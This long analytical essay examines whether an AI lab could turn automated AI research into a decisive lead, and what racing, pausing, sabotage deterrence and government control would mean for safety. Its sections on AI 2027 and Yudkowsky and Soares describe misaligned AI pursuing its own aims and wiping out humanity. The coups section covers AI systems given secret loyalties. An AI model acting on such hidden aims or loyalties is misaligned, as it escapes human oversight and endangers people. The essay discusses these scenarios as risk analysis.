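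The study's estimate of the elasticity depended on how it measured the computing input. With raw computing power, the estimate was 2.58. Because bigger models need bigger experiments, the study repeated the analysis using the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run. That estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

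I put little weight on the near-zero figure. Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research compute over time, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumes the number of frontier experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs they were comparing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. The 2.58 figure relies on the same assumption and on partly guessed wages, and there are only 27 observations.

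The true elasticity may be in between, which would still make an explosion much harder. At an elasticity of 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition requires r to exceed 1 divided by the weight of thinking in research. If thinking and chips count equally, r has to be above 2, which is higher than any central estimate in Tadepalli's comparison.

Cunningham and colleagues describe two further limits. Past algorithmic gains have helped mostly at large scale, so new ones might help less if training compute stopped growing. Some things also have little room for improvement. For example, no AI can more than double the speed of code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency. Automation could therefore produce a burst of progress that stalls once AI has used up the improvements it is good at.

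For a lab that wants a lead, whether chips limit research progress matters as much as r. If they do, automation favors the lab with the most chips, and better software alone will not give a smaller lab a decisive lead.

### From a gap in time to a gap in capability

A rival three months behind trails by a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles every six months, and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every month. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could turn into large differences in capability and power. Amodei made a similar point in a 2025 discussion of export controls, writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted by Whitfill and Wu).

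A gap like this would take a while to open. With r = 1.4 and a first doubling of six months, doublings become monthly only after about 28 months. The rival, three months behind, then trails by a factor of only about 4.5, because doublings were still slower than monthly during those three months. With r = 0.7, the gap shrinks over time.

The arithmetic also assumes that each lab works alone and follows the same path. A rival can quickly close the gap by stealing the leader's weights, or it can copy the leader's methods. A rival with more chips can run more automated researchers and overtake the leader. The factor of 8 also describes what a lab's systems could do, which may be far more than the lab lets them do. A leader that keeps its best model in testing gets little practical power from it.

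### Racing and safety

A lead might be worth having because it lets a lab take more care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

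Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

When competitors know each other's capabilities, a leader ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1. This is the highest level it can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can win only by dropping its own below s − Δ, so a win is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), which equals s − Δ when s = Δ/e.

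With e = 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4 and a 60 per cent chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.5 eliminates the risk. The model measures capability and safety on the same scale, so a lead of 0.5 is half the slowdown that complete safety requires. Roughly, if complete safety took two years of extra work, a three-month lead would be 0.125 and the leader would still run a 75 per cent risk. The model assumes that disaster is certain if the winner takes no precautions, so these percentages are not forecasts.

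The model therefore favours having a lead, but it does not show that racing to get one is safe, because it assigns teams their capabilities before they make any choices and gives them no way to work harder to get ahead. Suppose instead that a leader could sprint, extending its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 at a 10 per cent risk of disaster, again with e = 0.5. If the runner-up does nothing, the chance of a safe outcome rises from 40 to 54 per cent. If the runner-up sprints equally hard, the lead stays at 0.2 and the chance falls to 36 per cent, or lower if the runner-up's sprint is dangerous too. Openly seeking a decisive lead could also raise enmity, e, because a rival has more to lose from a decisive lead than from an ordinary one. The lab would then need a larger lead for the same level of safety.

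Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, their formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability. It rises to 42 per cent if each also knows the other's, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has reason to take fewer safety precautions.

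Additional teams usually make matters worse. Increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the 42 per cent to 67 per cent. The exception is a race in which teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In such a race, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

The finding on information complicates the case for coordinated pacing, which requires labs to know where their rivals stand. But the teams in this model cannot make agreements. If labs could check on one another and hold one another to a deal, openness might well make them safer. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need, and they recommend reducing enmity through shared technology, joint projects and common aims.

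### AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a race to automate AI research and gives it two endings. A fictional American lab called OpenBrain automates its research and pulls ahead, but China steals one of its models and a Chinese lab stays only months behind. In late 2027 OpenBrain finds signs that its best AI is misaligned. In the race ending, it carries on because it fears losing its lead, and its AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the slowdown ending, it shuts the suspect model down, rebuilds from safer ones and receives computing power from other American labs. Humanity survives, and a small committee controls enormously powerful AI.

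The slowdown ending of AI 2027 shows how a lab could use up its lead on safety work, and the race ending shows why it might not dare to. Neither is evidence of what a real lab would do. The scenario's dates are easier to check, and the AI Futures Project, which published it, has revised its forecasts several times.

In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid 2028. The August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), shortened the group's timelines only slightly. At that point Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds that before 2029 there would be a superhuman AI researcher, an AI so good that a lab would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it.

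By November the whole group thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless labs deliberately slowed down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the scenario. They based this on METR's estimate for Anthropic, so the uncertainty in that estimate carries over to their forecast.

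The forecast also depends on how fast AI learns to judge research. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a variant of the group's model in which AI improves much more slowly at telling whether a good test result will hold up in real use. This moves the date when AI can do nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. I find the slower variant at least as believable, because this kind of judgement is hard to train when it is hard to check, and AI's measured performance is also weakest at choosing what to work on.

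### What a waiting period would cost

The group has also modelled the restraints that Amodei proposed and those that Anthropic adopted. Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low.

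These estimates are all medians of wide distributions. The estimate for 60 to 90 days assumes the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only significantly stronger models. The 14-day estimate assumes the wait lasts throughout the takeoff, but Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate delays to superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays aren't longer because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. These results agree with Lifland's but aren't independent support, because they come from the same model.

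If Anthropic waited alone and its rivals kept their pace, the delay would shorten its lead by the same amount. A wait of two to four weeks would leave most of a three-month lead intact, while a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up all of it. The same delay would also set Anthropic back further as research sped up. A lab that falls two weeks behind loses about 5 per cent in relative capability when capability doubles every six months, and more than a quarter when it doubles every month.

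## Arguments over what a lead could be used for

How much a lab should mind falling a few weeks behind depends on what it would do with a lead. Amodei's fullest answer is in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay mostly about the good AI could do. In it he describes a lead held by a coalition of democracies and does not ask for one for Anthropic.

### The entente

Amodei calls the plan an "entente strategy", after a forthcoming paper on roughly the same idea from RAND, an American policy institute. A coalition of democracies would first secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. That should give the coalition a clear, though perhaps temporary, advantage in powerful AI.

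The coalition then uses AI to gain military superiority and offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries accept, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually they are better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer than facing a stronger enemy.

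China's government would have to concede a lot to accept this last step. Amodei also wants democracies to use their superior AI to get information into autocracies through channels the authorities cannot block, and he hopes this will gradually move those countries towards democracy. If China's government took the bargain, it would be agreeing to stop competing with a coalition that hoped to see it replaced.

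In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* proposed a second use for the lead, which was to give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. They would gain this time by denying China chips for a few years, and a common legal framework would restrain the race among their own companies. Amodei had also changed his view of automated research. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he expected AI to help build better AI, but thought the effect would be smaller than people might imagine. By 2026 he thought AI might be one or two years from building its successors autonomously, and he feared that whoever led at that point could keep extending the lead.

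*Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, turns the entente into something closer to an alliance with rules. Members would share chips freely and deny them to outsiders, coordinate their safety regulation, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. "Less naturally aligned" countries could join if they met the standards, and each country would keep authority over its own affairs. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. This offer is easier to accept than the 2024 one, but China's government would still have to give up much of its surveillance.

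None of these essays explains why one particular lab should be ahead. Export controls help OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic. The coalition's lead is the distance between its best lab and China's best, so it would shrink very little if Anthropic slowed down while close American rivals carried on. Fear of China is therefore an argument against all American labs stopping at once, but a poor one for a single lab to sprint. It would apply to a single lab only if that lab were so far ahead of its American rivals that stopping would shorten the coalition's lead by months.

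### Aschenbrenner's margin for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a blunter case for an American lead in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. One chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, could decide a war. In an abstract for a 2024 talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, he envisaged hundreds of millions of AI systems automating AI research and so producing superintelligence.

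Aschenbrenner's example of what a lead could do is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. The comparison skips a stage, because the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, while a lab with a better model can only design them. Aschenbrenner answers that superhuman hacking might be enough at first, and that automated factories would follow. The hacking is more plausible because it doesn't require factories.

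The other half of Aschenbrenner's case is safety. Current training relies on people judging what models do, and another chapter, *IIIc. Superalignment*, calls for a method that still works when people can no longer follow the models' work. Finding one might mean stopping for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or giving a large share of computing power to alignment. A country two years ahead could use part of its lead for this, but one only two months ahead could not, and Aschenbrenner expects that it would race.

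He dismisses a treaty made before the race is settled. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because each superpower kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that cheated could win everything. He therefore thinks the United States should first make it clear that it will win, and then offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and in return China would accept safety norms and limits on proliferation. The promise of non-interference makes this a better offer to Beijing than the one Amodei proposed the same year, although China would have to trust a country that no longer needed to keep its word.

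The plan needs a longer lead than the United States has. Amodei says Chinese models are seldom more than six to twelve months behind, so a six-month stop would use up at least half of that lead. The politics have also not gone as Aschenbrenner expected. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds his forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions, and notes that the United States has loosened its export controls, although Aschenbrenner expected it to tighten security.

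### If nobody can control what the winner builds

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, calls the entente a "suicide race". In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues that, unlike in an ordinary arms race, both sides lose as soon as either finishes, because labs are closer to building human-level AI than to knowing how to control it. He thinks an American sprint virtually guarantees a Chinese one, and that both sides will then cut corners. He would have each country allow AI tools that meet national safety standards, and hold back general AI until its developers can quantify the risk, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must. Countries would do this out of self-interest, he argues, just as they regulate drugs and aircraft, and the United States and China could later press the rest of the world to follow.

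Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute, go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers train AI systems but do not design the aims those systems end up with. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superintelligence built by anything like present methods would pursue its own aims and kill everyone, no matter who built it. If they are right, a democracy would gain nothing by building one first.

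Amodei replies that this mistakes a loose argument about incentives for proof. In Anthropic's research, models pick up a range of humanlike characters from their training text, and later training selects among these. They do not single-mindedly pursue one goal. He accepts a more moderate worry, that some models will develop persistent and destructive behaviour for reasons nobody predicted, and he thinks careful work can reduce that risk. On this view, it matters a great deal who builds the system and how much time they have.

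Amodei is right that nobody has shown catastrophe to be certain, but that does not make racing safe. If the danger depends on how carefully AI is developed, then rushing increases it. METR could not confidently rule out misalignment even in the models Anthropic had in July. One commenter on Tegmark's post traced the real disagreement to how people weigh losing control of AI against permanent dictatorship. Suppose racing makes an authoritarian state 20 percentage points less likely to control the most powerful AI. Suppose also that such a state would have a 50% chance of making its rule permanent, and that permanent dictatorship would be half as bad as losing control of AI. Racing is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the risk of losing control (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5). These numbers are only illustrative, but anyone who favours racing has to believe either that it adds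 little risk or that the danger from China is very high.

### Whether rivals would let it happen

A coalition that tried to pull decisively ahead might never succeed, because its rivals would have reason to stop it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, made this argument in 2025. If a state sees a rival close to superintelligence, it fears that the rival may keep control of its AI and dominate everyone else, or lose control and endanger everyone. Sabotage looks better than either outcome. It could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. If every state expects to be sabotaged, none tries to pull decisively ahead. The three call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear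 doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

Aschenbrenner saw the same incentive, and he warns in a footnote to his chapter that states will want to disable enemy computing clusters before a leader gains a permanent advantage. The Current Affairs essay *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which other countries see one country's defensive steps as preparations for attack. The entente is an obvious case, since it aims openly at military superiority. Amodei's doubts about nuclear deterrence make the dilemma worse. He fears that powerful AI could find and strike nuclear submarines, and a rival that shared this fear would want to act before such an AI existed.

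This kind of deterrence works only if a rival notices the attempt to gain a decisive lead in time. A nuclear programme needs enrichment plants and tests, which rivals can detect, but a lab can speed up automated research on chips it already runs, and labs' best models are private. Capability also rises gradually, so there may be no single event that everyone recognises as crossing a line. A state might wait too long, or attack an ordinary training run by mistake.

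Even a state that was sure of what it saw might hesitate to sabotage a rival. A cyberattack may delay the leader by only weeks if it has copies of its weights elsewhere, and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war. Defenders of MAIM can reply that the saboteur does not need certainty. Chinese spies inside American labs might know roughly how far along the labs were, and a real chance of losing its data centres could deter a government from seeking dominance. The threat of sabotage probably makes an open bid for dominance dangerous, but it can't be relied on to prevent a quiet one. The secrecy needed for a quiet bid would also stop outsiders from checking whether the lab was being careful.

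### Who would hold the power

If the technical work goes well, nobody sabotages it, and one lab or state gains a decisive lead with an AI that does as it is told, somebody still has to give the instructions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought, describes how people could use AI to seize power. Would-be dictators have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse, but AI could do their work instead. The paper warns of AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems trained to have secret loyalties, and a small group with sole access to abilities that nobody else can match. A lab with a decisive lead would have such access from the start, even if it had never sought power.

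Amodei agrees that labs are among the threats. He ranks AI companies fourth among the actors who might use AI to seize power, behind China's Communist Party, democracies with competitive AI and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He writes that companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they have the models, the expertise and daily contact with enormous numbers of users, whom they could "brainwash". He suggests that they publicly promise not to privately stockpile military hardware or let individuals use huge amounts of computing power without accountability. By June he thought AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments. In his policy essay, he offers Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as one of several checks he thinks necessary.

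Amodei's own ranking implies that Anthropic should not want a decisive lead for itself. Several labs at about the same level can check one another, and a government can turn to a second lab if the first misbehaves. Both checks disappear if one lab is far ahead. But some safety measures also concentrate power, as the pooling of computing resources does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

Spreading a lead across a coalition helps with this, but less than it seems to. The United States would hold most of the coalition's models, and Amodei worries that democracies could use these tools against their own citizens, because so few people are needed to operate them. His remedies include a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and an off switch that courts could control. Such rules have to be in place before the AI is. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes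 the same point about institutions generally, and recommends starting early on new forms of governance and on AI tools that help groups make decisions.

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, objects to a chief executive setting the pace of AI. The objection applies to restraint as well as speed, because Anthropic can decide to wait 14 days, or to stop waiting, without the consent of anyone outside the company. Amodei's best answer is that he is asking for a law that would take such decisions away from him. Lifland supports giving government the power to block both releases and internal training. He expects bitter disputes over individual decisions but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own products.

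### Pausing first

Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, disagrees with Amodei and Aschenbrenner that the lead should come before an agreement with China. Lifland favours an early pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. American labs would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. They would then go as slowly as they could without losing, while the government worked to slow China down.

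The case for this depends on safety research taking longer than any lead the United States has. The group does not believe anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up safety research. Extending the lead by automating research does not obviously help, because it also brings dangerous systems closer.

Amodei considers a halt untenable. He thinks the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that other companies would build it almost as fast, and that authoritarian states would carry on because nobody could enforce a ban on them. Verification is a serious problem for any deal. But Lifland's plan allows for China refusing, so it should be judged by how much the United States would lose by proposing a deal.

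Pausing research to negotiate may sacrifice less of the American lead than Amodei implies. He puts China several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and a pause in research would not close that gap. American companies could keep building data centres during the talks and resume research with more computing power. Chinese labs would also have fewer new American methods to copy. The algorithmic lead would shrink, and a long negotiation could eliminate it, so the government would need to set a deadline in advance. With a deadline, trying for a deal first looks better than racing first, unless China would use the talks to catch up undetected.

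### The government's hand on the lead

The American government has adopted parts of Amodei's entente without its restraint. The Trump administration named its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In December 2025 it brought Israel, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United Kingdom into a coalition to protect supplies for chips and AI, from minerals to data centres, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve ‘Pax Silica’ Through AI*. This resembles the entente's first step, but there is no particular reason for a supply-chain alliance to make its members give up AI surveillance.

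Anthropic has asked for stricter controls on chip exports to China than it has got. In a submission to the White House in March 2025, it urged the government to extend export controls to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing rules. It also wanted countries to sign agreements against smuggling before they could host more than 50,000 American chips. These positions fit the entente and also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors. Ten months later, Amodei wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected even such modest proposals, and he blamed the amount of money at stake. Without effective controls, the buffer he wants to use for safety gets shorter.

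On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July, as Lawfare recounted that October. The interruption lasted 19 days, longer than the wait Anthropic later imposed on itself. Government concerns also forced OpenAI to stagger its release of GPT-5.6 the same month. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes the result as an ad hoc licensing regime.

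A lab holds its lead only as long as the state allows. The June order concerned access to finished models, but a government willing to withdraw a product over security would hardly ignore a lab close to a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner expected the government to take over the leading labs and thought that it should. Anthropic's promises about how it would use a lead cannot bind officials. A lab might build up a lead to use for a year of safety work, and then find that officials wanted to use it for weapons.

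America's allies aren't assured of a share in the lead either. Axios reported that the European Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos in early July, and was using an OpenAI cybersecurity model in the meantime. The European Union would be an obvious member of Amodei's coalition, whose members would supposedly share the model.
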